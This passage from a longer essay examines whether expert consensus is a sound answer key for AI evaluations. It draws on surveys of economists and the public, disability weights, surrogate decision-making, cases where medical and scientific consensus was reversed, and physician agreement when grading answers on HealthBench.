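Caplan concludes that the public is systematically mistaken about economics. He points out that psychologists routinely show errors of judgment by comparing people's answers with established facts or accepted rules of logic and statistics, and that they treat disagreement with experts as evidence of bias.

His best evidence is that education moves non-economists towards economists' views on nearly every question where it makes a difference. After adjustment for other characteristics, 62 percent of the public would call high taxes a major problem, compared with 44 percent of those with postgraduate education and 40 percent of economists, so education closes about four-fifths of the gap. On petrol prices it closes only about a seventh. Some 81 percent of economists attributed the 1996 price rise to supply and demand, compared with 23 percent of the public and 31 percent of otherwise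 similar people with postgraduate education. The remaining gap could reflect economists' specialist knowledge or a habit of thought they pick up from one another.

Few of the 37 questions have an established answer of the kind psychologists use. Statistics can't show whether executives are paid "too much", and although they can show whether family incomes kept up with prices, the answer depends on the measure of inflation. A writer on Econlib, an economics website, asks why Caplan labels the difference between economists and the public "bias" but has no label for the difference between his own views and the average economist's. Caplan treats economists' average answers as ground truth, and consensus benchmarks rest on the same assumption about experts. His results therefore measure how far the public differs from economists, and they measure the public's errors only to the extent that economists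 are right.

Sapienza and Zingales tested knowledge more directly. For three statements on which the groups were far apart, they told a new sample of the public that "nearly all economic experts agree" before asking the question. Support for a carbon tax over car standards rose only from 23 to 26 percent, and belief that NAFTA had been good for Americans rose only from 46 to 51 percent. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55 to 42 percent. With samples of this size, chance could easily explain the three-point rise but not the thirteen-point fall.

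Sapienza and Zingales conclude that informing people of what experts think would not close the gap. That conclusion is sound, but it does not show that the public already knows what economists know. Respondents learned what experts think but not why, and someone who would reject "experts agree" might accept an explanation. Another result is more direct evidence of what the public knows. When they asked what car standards would do to car prices, 70 percent of the public said prices would rise, so most people understood at least one cost of the policy that economists considered more expensive.

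The Pew and Anthropic surveys included no experiment of this kind, but some of their forecasts can eventually be checked. By 2030, for example, it should be possible to tell whether AI can make a Nobel-level discovery. Such checks will show who was better informed about what AI can do, but they won't settle whether the experts or the public had the better view of whether AI is good for the country.

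### Different readings and different trust

Economists and the public may also have been answering different questions. About 92 percent of economists agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment by the end of 2010, but only 53 percent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, the figures were 46 and 43 percent. Sapienza and Zingales hypothesize that economists took the first statement literally, so that a single extra job would make it true, while ordinary people took it as asking whether the stimulus had been worthwhile. Members of the Chicago panel also answer by name in front of their colleagues, which gives them a reason to read statements literally. Asking each group to explain what the statement meant could test this hypothesis.

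Averages can cause a similar misunderstanding. Suppose a trade agreement gives ten people $1,000 each and costs each of the other 90 people $50. The group gains $55 per person on average, but 90 percent of its members are worse off. An economist would agree that people are better off "on average", while most of the group would say from experience that they were not. This can explain the result on NAFTA. When Sapienza and Zingales asked people why they thought NAFTA had harmed the average citizen, 20 percent answered that they were personally worse off. Across the 19 questions, though, statements about average effects did not have significantly larger gaps than the others, so averaging can't explain the pattern as a whole.

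The evidence for distrust as an explanation is stronger. An economist who prefers a carbon tax probably assumes that the government will return the money to taxpayers. Sapienza and Zingales asked people who preferred car standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to cut their other taxes to compensate. Only 17 percent said they would. Of those who gave reasons for refusing, 51 percent didn't trust the government to return the money and 14 percent didn't trust experts. Members of the public who trusted the government more were more likely to support the carbon tax, but trust made no such difference among economists.

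These people were judging the policy they expected to get, while the economists were judging one in which everything worked as described, so their disagreement did not come from a mistake about economics. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a phone ban would help pupils may assume that the school office will pass on urgent messages, and a parent who doubts this is considering a different ban. An answer key would need to state such assumptions before either answer could fairly be marked wrong.

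Sapienza and Zingales also found that the gap tended to be widest where economists agreed most. For every ten additional points of uncertainty among economists, the gap was about four points smaller. The result rests on 19 questions and is significant only at the 10 percent level. If the pattern holds, benchmark builders, who usually keep the items with the most agreement, are also keeping the items on which experts differ most from everyone else. Zingales sits on the Chicago panel and directed the centre that runs it, but he and Sapienza warn against using its answers as a policy tool.

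Comparing the economists only with Democrats who had at least moderate trust in markets, a group with similar political attitudes, reduced the average gap from 35 to 30 points. Broad attitudes therefore explain a small part of the gap. What people want for themselves and for others is harder to measure, and none of the four surveys measured it separately from what people expect.

The Pew survey comes closest. The public and experts worried about equally that people would get inaccurate information from AI (66 percent of the public and 70 percent of experts were highly concerned). But 57 percent of the public were highly concerned that AI would weaken connections between people, compared with 37 percent of experts. The public may expect AI to do more damage to relationships, or it may mind the damage more. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 56 percent feared becoming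 mentally dependent on AI, second only to the 64 percent who feared job losses. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, also said the public worries that AI will erode basic human abilities. Such worries depend partly on how much a person values doing things unaided, which experts don't learn from studying machine learning.

### Whose judgment sets the weight of a disease

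Health researchers have had to decide whose judgments of welfare to use, because their statistics need a number. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much healthy life the world loses to each disease and injury. It counts years lost to early death and adds years lived in poor health, each multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death):

healthy years lost to living with a condition = people affected × years lived with it × disability weight

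If blindness has a weight of 0.6, a thousand people who are blind for a year together lose 600 years of healthy life, compared with 200 if the weight is 0.2. A government that sets priorities by these totals would have much less reason to pay for eye surgery under the lower weight.

In the 1990s, the study took its weights from a panel of health professionals who met in Geneva and considered choices between groups of patients. One question was how many people with a given condition would have to gain a year of life to equal the value of an extra year for 1,000 healthy people. If a panelist answered 2,500 for blindness, the implied weight was 1 − 1,000/2,500, or 0.6. Doctors and nurses were an understandable choice because they have seen many conditions and can compare them. Critics objected that a small group of professionals could not speak for the world's population, and that the question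 treated a year of a disabled person's life as worth less.

For the 2010 edition, Joshua Salomon and colleagues replaced these judgments with answers from the public, as they describe in *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury* (2012). They received answers from 30,230 people through household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and an open web survey. Most questions briefly described two people in lay terms and asked which was healthier. The more often respondents picked a condition as less healthy, the higher its weight. Salomon and colleagues used a second set of questions comparing the benefits of health programmes to place the results on the scale from 0 to 1.

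The old and new weights were fairly similar overall, with a correlation of 0.70, but many milder conditions dropped sharply. So did several disabilities that the professionals had considered severe:

| Condition | Health professionals, 1990s | 2010 edition | 2013 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | about 0.60 | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Paraplegia (with treatment, in the later editions) | about 0.67 | 0.047 | 0.296 |
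| Complete hearing loss | about 0.33 | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Infertility | about 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The study changed the question as well as the respondents, so its results alone don't show that the public takes a milder view of disability than doctors do. The professionals had decided whose lives to extend, while the public decided who was healthier. A person can reasonably regard someone who is infertile as perfectly healthy and still think infertility a great misfortune. Salomon and colleagues wanted the weights to measure health rather than overall well-being, so the low figure for infertility doesn't show that the public thinks it hardly matters.

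The wording had a large effect too. In 2010 the description of complete hearing loss covered little more than being unable to hear. For the 2013 edition the team added surveys in four European countries and rewrote some descriptions. The new description of hearing loss mentioned difficulty communicating and the worry, depression or loneliness that often follows, and the condition's weight rose more than sixfold. Respondents who had never known a deaf person had to rely on the description. Doctors would have needed it less, which supports using the original panel.

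The surveys from different countries agreed closely, each having a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except for Bangladesh at 0.75. This is good evidence that people in very different places rank health problems in a similar order. It is weaker evidence about how bad each problem is, because people can agree that paraplegia is less healthy than infertility but disagree about how much either one makes a life worse. More than half of the respondents came through the web survey and were therefore self-selected.

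### The view of people with the condition

Neither the Geneva panel nor the surveys gave any special weight to people who had the conditions, whose answers can be very different from other people's. Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked emergency doctors, nurses and technicians to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury. Of these staff, 18 percent thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 percent of a comparison group with such injuries said they were. Seventeen percent of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86 percent of the injured people reported one.

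These emergency workers treat people when the injury is at its worst and seldom meet them five years later, which could explain some of the difference. But pessimism about disability is common among other doctors too. For *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care* (2021), Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 American doctors, and 82 percent thought that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. For *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54 percent of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their own quality of life good or excellent.

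Both results can be true. If 54 percent of disabled people have a good or excellent quality of life and 80 percent of other people do, the doctors are right about the average but could still be wrong about most of the patients they meet. People who volunteer for an interview may also be doing better than those who decline. Gerhart's comparison is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Even if the comparison group had missed half of all people with severe injuries, and none of those missed was glad to be alive, 46 percent of people with severe injuries would still be glad to be alive, far above the 18 percent of staff who expected to feel that way.

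Alternatively, patients may describe their lives as better than they feel, perhaps out of pride or because they compare themselves with sicker people. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) addressed this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. They gave 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 matched healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to record their mood at random moments. The two groups' moods did not differ detectably, though healthy people predicted that dialysis would make them much less happy. Pride and comparison are less likely to distort reports of momentary mood than descriptions of a whole life. But with only 49 pairs, the study could have missed a modest difference in mood.

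Studies that follow people through the onset of a disability are less reassuring. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated with Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used large German and British surveys that questioned the same people year after year. Life satisfaction dropped by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations after people became disabled, with larger drops for more severe disability, and it recovered little in later years. Mood and life satisfaction are different, so Lucas and Riis may both be right. A hedonist would rely more on Riis's evidence, while someone who equates well-being with life satisfaction would rely more on Lucas's. A panel of doctors rating dialysis or paralysis would have to say whether it is judging mood or life satisfaction.

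### Relatives' predictions

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors usually turn to relatives, who know the patient's character and beliefs. Relatives' predictions can be scored, unlike a panel's view of a good life. Researchers describe a hypothetical illness to patients who can still answer and ask whether they would want a treatment such as resuscitation. They also ask a relative to predict the patient's answer, and score the prediction against what the patient chose.

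David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 studies of this kind in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, covering 19,526 pairs of answers. Relatives and other representatives predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 percent of the time. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, so close acquaintance helps. Representatives chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

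Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested a possible remedy in *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication*. They randomly assigned 401 older patients and their chosen representatives to different procedures, some of which included a written statement of the patient's wishes and a discussion of it. None of the procedures made the representatives' predictions more accurate. The patients' own answers are also an imperfect standard, because people in these studies were imagining illnesses they didn't have and may have chosen differently once ill. Yet a patient may want a spouse to decide even at the risk of a wrong prediction, because they trust that person or want to spare the family a dispute.

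If a husband or wife mispredicts a third of such choices, a panel that has never met the patient can hardly know what that patient would want. The panel may still know what most patients want, which could be enough for general advice. But the panel's judgment is a poor basis for marking an AI system wrong when it recommends asking the patient.

### Adaptation

The case for giving priority to the people affected is that they have evidence nobody else has. A wheelchair user knows what daily life in a wheelchair is like, while a doctor sees them at clinic visits. Healthy respondents have to imagine the loss, and they tend to picture the first weeks of a disability and overlook the skills and interests that people develop later. The people affected also have to live with any decision based on the answers, which is a reason to give their opinion weight even when others are equally well informed.

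The main objection is that people adapt to bad circumstances, which can distort their reports. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have been deprived for a long time may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 percent reported being ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows. A health ministry that relied on these reports alone would have given priority to the men, but Sen argues that the widows had learned to regard poor health as normal.

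Adaptation doesn't always distort people's reports, however. A blind person who has learned to read braille and travel alone has a better life than in the first month of blindness, so their report of improvement is accurate. The widows had gained nothing except lower expectations. Researchers can look for this difference by checking whether people know about the alternatives, and whether their answers change when they learn more or their circumstances improve.

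In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues compared how current and former patients rated life with a colostomy, in which bowel surgery leaves the patient with an external bag. Former patients, whose surgeons had since reversed the operation, rated it worse than current patients did. Former patients seem the better judges because they have experienced both conditions, but they are relying on memory, which relief at being rid of the bag may have coloured. Experience alone does not settle how bad life with a colostomy is, since two groups who had both lived with one disagreed.

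In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that observers dismiss a disabled person's satisfaction as mere adaptation because they have already assumed that disability is bad. They don't dismiss the satisfaction of people who have adapted to being short or to living in a cold country. Her argument implies that anyone who overrules a satisfied person needs evidence beyond the fact that the person adapted. The widows' reports can still be overruled, because there is independent reason to think that illness and hunger harmed them. Doctors and healthy respondents have also adapted to their own circumstances, so their answers deserve the same scrutiny.

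How much adaptation matters depends partly on the account of well-being. If a widow really was content, a hedonist would count her contentment in full and question only whether she reported it accurately. A desire theorist might ask what she would have wanted if she had known that better health was possible. An objective list theorist would count her illness against her well-being however she felt. These theorists would also disagree about the later rise in pupils' reported well-being under the phone bans that Allcott and colleagues studied. School may have become a better place, or pupils may have stopped missing their phones. To find out which, a researcher would need to ask pupils who had moved between schools with and without a ban, and even they might disagree, as the colostomy patients did.

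## Expert consensus that was later reversed

The colostomy patients rated the same condition differently after their circumstances changed, and experts also revise their answers when they encounter new evidence or arguments. A consensus reversal occurs when most experts reject a position that most experts once held. Medicine has the fullest record of reversals, because doctors publish their recommendations and researchers sometimes test them.

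### Established practices that failed in trials

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) covers the 2,044 original articles that the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested a practice that doctors already used. The established practice did no better than a lesser treatment in 146 of the 363 articles (40 percent) and did better in 138 (38 percent). The other 79 were inconclusive.

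In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) widened the search to cover JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal from 2011 to 2017, counting only randomised trials. They found 3,017 trials of a medical practice and set aside 1,373 because the practice was new. Of the remaining 1,644 trials, 415 went against the established practice. The team dropped 19 of these because a systematic review, which combines the studies on a question, had supported the practice, leaving 396 reversals.

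Those 396 reversals make up 6 percent of all the articles, 13 percent of the randomised trials, or 24 percent of the trials that could have produced a reversal. The choice of denominator matters as much in cancer research. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists 64 reversals in leading cancer journals, which is 4 percent of the randomised trials but 13 percent of those on established practices.

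These figures are reversal rates among the practices that were tested, not among all medical practices. Researchers rarely pay for a trial of something nobody doubts, and no ethics committee would let them withhold insulin from diabetic children. Suppose 100 of 1,000 established practices are useless. If researchers test 100 practices and concentrate on the doubtful ones, they might include 40 that are useless and 60 that work. They would then report a reversal rate of 40 percent when the true error rate is 10 percent. The figures can also miss errors, since a bad practice that nobody questions is never counted.

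Some of the 396 reversals did not overturn a consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called a practice established if doctors used it outside trials or a guideline recommended it, whether or not most experts approved. One reversal concerned vitamin A for newborns, which an international advisory group supported but the World Health Organization had declined to recommend for lack of evidence. Another concerned yearly mammograms for women in their forties. In the trial they cited, the breast cancer death rate was 17 percent lower among screened women, but the difference could have been due to chance, so Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted the result against screening. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force went back to recommending mammograms from the age of 40.

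Even if all 1,644 established practices worked, trials with a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit would miss it in about 164 cases. Systematic reviews supported 209 of the 396 reversals, so chance is unlikely to explain most of those 209, although each review included the original trial. The other 187 reversals are less certain.

### Sleeping on the front

In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noted that about two-thirds of infants thought to have suffocated were lying face down, though most babies at the time did not sleep that way. Health officials began a short-lived campaign against the position. Woolley, a paediatrician, covered babies' faces with blankets and with a rubber sheet, and reported that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet. He also objected that the suffocation theory made parents feel guilty. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping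 Position* (2026) lists further warnings against face-down sleeping from 1954 and 1965.

In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) traced advice on how to put babies to sleep through 83 books and pamphlets. Benjamin Spock, whose *Baby and Child Care* was a standard guide for parents, recommended putting babies on their backs in his 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. He later justified the 1956 advice by saying that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. Many books recommended the front from the mid-1950s until 1988, though others continued to recommend the side or back.

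Gilbert and colleagues also pooled the research year by year to find out when a careful reader could have seen the danger. By 1970, two studies had compared babies who died suddenly with living babies. In their combined data, the odds of sudden death were almost three times as high for front sleepers as for back sleepers. Nobody published another study of sleeping position until 1986, although several teams had collected data. Britain began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991, and sudden infant deaths then fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the earlier advice led to about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, on the rough assumption that the death rate would otherwise have been the same as it was just after the campaign.

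The evidence available in 1970 looks stronger in hindsight than it did at the time. The pooled estimate was compatible with anything from a 15 percent increase in the odds to a sevenfold increase, and one of the two investigators doubted his own result because it depended on how he measured position.

Experts who looked at how babies fared under their own advice would also have underestimated the danger of front sleeping. Families who follow health advice tend to have a lower risk of losing a baby for other reasons, so while books recommended front sleeping, the babies who slept that way came disproportionately from low-risk families. Front sleeping multiplied the odds of death by about 3 in studies from before the advice changed, and by about 7 in later studies.

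### Early peanuts

Peanut allergy was becoming more common in the 1990s, and parents of allergic children were more likely than others to report having introduced peanuts early, though they may just have remembered it better. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised families with a history of food allergy to keep peanuts from their children until the age of three. Kusari, Han and Eichenfield (2018) report in *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* that this advice was based on expert consensus, not clinical evidence. The academy reasoned that avoidance could hardly do harm because a child loses little by going without peanuts. European societies had looked at much the same indirect evidence a year earlier and recommended avoidance only until five months.

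In the mid-2000s, British researchers noticed that Jewish children in Britain were far more likely to have peanut allergy than Jewish children in Israel, where parents often gave babies a peanut snack. In 2008, the American Academy of Pediatrics conceded that it had no convincing evidence that delaying peanut prevented allergy, but it offered no further guidance, according to *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*.

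Researchers then ran a trial called LEAP, in which they randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until the age of five. *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports the results, which were published in 2015. Of the children assigned to avoid peanut, 17.2 percent developed the allergy, compared with 3.2 percent of those assigned to eat it, so eating peanut prevented about one case for every seven infants. By 2017 an American expert panel was recommending early peanut for most of the children covered by the old advice to avoid it.

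*Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* attributes part of the rise in peanut allergy to the old advice. LEAP makes that plausible, but the allergy was already increasing before 2000, which was why the academy gave the advice. Researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported in 2025 that the share of young patients diagnosed with a peanut allergy fell from 0.79 to 0.45 percent after the new guidelines. They compared different periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

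### Hormone therapy after the menopause

Doctors began prescribing oestrogen after the menopause in the 1940s. In the 1970s researchers linked it to cancer of the womb lining, so doctors added a second hormone, a progestogen, to reduce that risk. By the 1990s hormone therapy was among the most commonly prescribed treatments in the United States. Doctors used it to relieve hot flushes, and many also expected it to prevent heart disease because women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks. But those women also tended to be healthier and better off, so the hormones may not have been the cause. The same problem obscured the danger of front sleeping.

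The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested the idea by randomly assigning women to take hormones or a placebo. In 2002 the researchers stopped the trial of the combined treatment early. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, they found 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then required a prominent boxed warning on hormone products, and many women stopped taking them.

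In November 2025 the FDA began to remove the warning. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that the change covers more than 20 products and that doctors were divided over it. The FDA's parent department, HHS (2025), argued that the original increase in breast cancer was not statistically significant. That was fair in 2002, when the result was borderline, but longer follow-up of the same women left little doubt about the increase. According to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves Drug Labeling Changes to 6 Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026), the first new labels remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning but keep the warning about womb cancer for oestrogen taken alone.

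A benchmark item asking whether hormone therapy is good for women after the menopause might have had "yes" as its answer in 1995 and "no" in 2003. Neither answer would be adequate now. The Women's Health Initiative trial overturned the belief that hormones prevent heart disease in the women it studied, whose average age was 63, but not the belief that they relieve hot flushes. A woman of 51 who can't sleep stands to benefit more from hormones than a woman of 63 without symptoms, and usually faces less risk.

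### Economists and the minimum wage

In 1987 a New York Times editorial, quoted in Star Tribune's *A new consensus on the minimum wage* (2021), cited a "virtual consensus" of economists that a higher minimum wage would put poor people out of work. According to a common account, 90 percent of economists surveyed in the late 1970s said that minimum wages substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers, but in 2015 only 26 percent of the Chicago panel said so of a $15 minimum. FEE, a free-market organisation, quotes this account from Bloomberg in order to criticise it.

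These figures come from different groups answering different questions. When the Chicago organisers later asked, without the word "substantially", whether a $15 minimum wage would lower employment in many states, 45 percent agreed. The 26 percent figure also excludes the 38 percent who were uncertain.

Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021) make a fairer comparison in *Consensus among economists 2020*. They compare four surveys, including their own, that asked members of the American Economic Association to respond to the same statement, that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers. They left out the survey of the late 1970s because it drew its sample differently.

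| Survey | Agree | Agree with provisos | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 62.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| 2000 | 45.6% | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| 2011 | 40.0% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| 2020–21 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.0% |

The share of economists who agreed without provisos halved in thirty years, but 65 percent still agreed either outright or with provisos, so the consensus weakened but did not reverse. An evaluation builder who counted both responses as agreement would have kept the same answer throughout. One who used the most common response would have changed the answer from "agree" to "agree with provisos" by 2020–21, when "agree with provisos" led "disagree" by one or two respondents.

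Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage* credits David Card and Alan Krueger with much of the shift. In the early 1990s they compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, and found no loss of jobs. The dispute has continued since, and Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, point out that economists disagree even about what the existing studies show when taken together. So an evaluator can't settle the item by replacing the old consensus with a new one.

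### The diagnosis of homosexuality

The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, published in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second, published in 1968, classified it as a sexual deviation. In December 1973, the association's board voted to remove homosexuality from the manual.

*Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) describes how weak the evidence had been for diagnosing homosexuality as a mental disorder. Psychiatrists had generalised from patients who sought their help, and some theorists had generalised from prisoners. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave psychological tests to 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more disturbance among the gay men. Her small sample could not rule out a modest difference, but it did refute the common belief that all gay men were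 severely disturbed. American psychiatrists mostly ignored this kind of research.

Hooker's results were one of several causes of the change. Gay activists disrupted the association's meetings in 1970 and 1971, and its leaders then invited some of them to speak. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer, disguised to protect his career, told colleagues about discrimination against gay psychiatrists. Meanwhile a subcommittee under Robert Spitzer had to decide what a mental disorder is. Spitzer concluded that disorders regularly cause a person distress or generally impair social functioning, and that homosexuality in itself does neither.

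*Mental Disorder* (Telles-Correia, Saraiva and Gonçalves, 2018) says that one purpose of Spitzer's formal definition was to justify removing homosexuality from the list of disorders. That does not make it a bad definition, but the committee could not have arrived at it by measurement. Someone in 1973 could accept all of Hooker's results and still call homosexuality a disorder because it departed from what they considered normal development. Someone else could believe that gay people suffered more distress than others and attribute it to discrimination, as researchers do today according to *Sexual orientation and gender identity*.

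Opponents of removing homosexuality from the manual forced a referendum, and 58 percent of the 10,000 members who voted upheld the board's decision. The opponents then complained that science cannot be decided by a vote. Drescher replies that they had asked for the vote themselves, which is true but does not answer the complaint. A better answer is that part of the question was never scientific, because psychiatrists can measure distress but have to choose whether distress is what makes something a disorder. The manual kept a diagnosis for people unhappy about being gay until 1987. Before then, critics had asked whether short people unhappy about their height were ill too.

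### Fact, trade-off or value

| Case | What changed | Basis of the earlier view | From contrary evidence to new position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant sleep | Fact | Untested theory about choking | 1970 to 1991 |
| Early peanuts | Fact | Expert opinion and parents' memories | 2015 to 2017 |
| Hormone therapy | Fact, then trade-off | Comparisons of women who chose hormones with women who did not | 2002 to 2003, revised from 2025 |
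| Minimum wage | Belief about a fact, still disputed | Economic theory and older statistics | Early 1990s onwards |
| Homosexuality as a disorder | Value and fact | Patients and prisoners | Late 1950s to 1973 |

Everyone who gave advice on sleep or peanuts wanted babies to live and stay well, so new data was enough to change their minds. The peanut advice did include a judgment that avoidance had no downside, but that was a factual error.

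Hormone therapy is harder to classify. The trial changed the evidence in 2002, but the later argument over the warnings is mostly about how to weigh a small risk of serious disease against years of disturbed sleep. Women can reasonably disagree about that, and so can regulators.

The economists' statement is a factual claim, but policymakers would face a trade-off even if everyone agreed with it. The US Congressional Budget Office projected in 2021 that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift almost a million people out of poverty.

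### Warning signs

The mistake in the peanut advice was the easiest to foresee, because the experts who gave it had no clinical evidence and a European panel had reached a much weaker conclusion from similar material. Someone reading the research on infant sleep in 1970 would have had good reason to doubt the advice, and books on the subject contradicted one another. A builder who required 75 percent agreement would probably have left that item out. The case for hormones looked better because many studies had similar findings, but they shared a flaw. Miller's conditions include varied evidence and a varied group of experts, and these studies were less varied than their number suggested.

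High agreement among experts would not have prevented the error of classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. The experts had excluded the people best placed to object, since a psychiatrist who spoke openly as a gay man risked his livelihood. They had also ignored evidence from outside the clinic. An outsider in 1960 could have seen both problems without knowing any psychiatry.

These signs are easier to recognize in hindsight. Prasad and colleagues found that almost as many established practices passed their tests as failed, and presumably somebody had doubted many of the ones that passed, too. Thin evidence is a reason to give a label less weight or to test it soon, but it doesn't show that the opposite label is correct.

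### How fast an answer key goes out of date

A fixed answer key loses accuracy as experts overturn its labels. If they overturn the same share of the remaining labels each year, then

share overturned = 1 − (1 − annual rate)^years

If 2 percent of expert labels are reversed each year, 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98^5) would be out of date after five years and 18 percent after ten. On a test of 1,000 items, that is 96 outdated labels after five years. If two AI systems scored three points apart on such a test, the outdated labels alone could account for the gap.

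Nobody knows how often expert consensus on questions about human interest is reversed, and we can't estimate the rate from studies of medical reversals because they cover only the practices that researchers chose to test. Surveys of economists give a rough idea for one field. By Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez's figures, the majority changed sides on 7 of 33 statements between 2000 and 2020–21, or about 1.2 percent a year. Among the 21 statements on which at least two-thirds of economists had agreed or disagreed in 2000, only 2 changed, or about 0.5 percent a year. Someone building an evaluation can therefore expect its answer key to stay current longer if they keep only items with strong agreement, at least in economics. Consensus can change much faster on questions that researchers are actively studying, as it did on the item about phone bans and test scores between May and November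 2026.

Labels on related questions also tend to fail together. The two statements that lost their large majorities were both about managing the economy. One said that governments should leave recessions to the Federal Reserve, and the other that the Federal Reserve should put low inflation first. Economists had already turned against both by 2011, after the financial crisis. Similarly, if a benchmark had thirty items on infant feeding, the LEAP trial could have overturned most of their labels in a single year.

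The formula dates a mistake from when experts noticed it, not when they made it. Putting babies to sleep on their fronts was already dangerous in 1956, when Spock began to recommend it. If experts overturn 2 percent of the labels each year and all of those labels concern fixed facts, then about 10 percent of the answer key was wrong when the builder published it, and experts merely discovered those mistakes over the next five years. Changes of value are different, because people still disagree about whether psychiatrists in 1973 discovered an error or adopted a better standard.

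### Correction as a defence of experts

Defenders of expert consensus can cite these cases in its favour. Allergists ran the trial that overturned the advice on peanuts, and epidemiologists exposed the danger of putting babies to sleep on their fronts. A profession that never reversed itself would be more worrying, because it would probably not be testing its beliefs.

A profession's record of correcting its mistakes is a good reason to trust it over the long run, but correction can be slow and doesn't always start within the profession. Psychiatrists took up Hooker's findings only after protesters had interrupted their meetings. For more than thirty years, parents protected their babies by ignoring books that favoured front sleeping and keeping to the older custom of laying babies on their backs.

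The defence is much weaker for a fixed benchmark. The experts in these cases are trustworthy because they changed their answers, and a benchmark that copies the answers once does not include the trials, complaints and second votes that led to the changes. If developers in 2016 had trained an AI system to do well on an item written from the peanut advice of 2000, they would have taught it to give an answer that the LEAP trial had shown to be harmful in 2015.

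Issuing dated versions of the answer key would limit the damage, but the builder would still need an answer for each date. The American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its old peanut advice in 2008 and had no replacement before LEAP was published in 2015.

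## How far clinicians agree when they rate AI answers

An answer key can be unreliable even before new evidence overturns it, if equally qualified experts would grade the same answer differently. Health advice is a good area for measuring this disagreement because AI companies have recruited hundreds of clinicians to grade AI answers, and OpenAI has released tens of thousands of individual grades.

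### HealthBench

According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped OpenAI build HealthBench, a test released in 2025 that consists of 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, each worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer to someone with chest pain might gain points for telling them to call an ambulance and lose points for suggesting they wait until morning.

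Doctors could not read every answer from every new AI system, so another AI model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers. To check its grades, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 "consensus criteria", which are general enough to suit many conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

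How reassuring this is depends on how often the physicians agreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses the 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each case is one answer graded on one criterion. Of the 29,511 cases, 94.1 percent had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, and 77 percent of all grades were passes.

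These figures are enough for an approximate kappa. Two physicians who each passed 77 percent of answers at random would often agree by chance:

chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² = about 0.646

kappa = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = about 0.36
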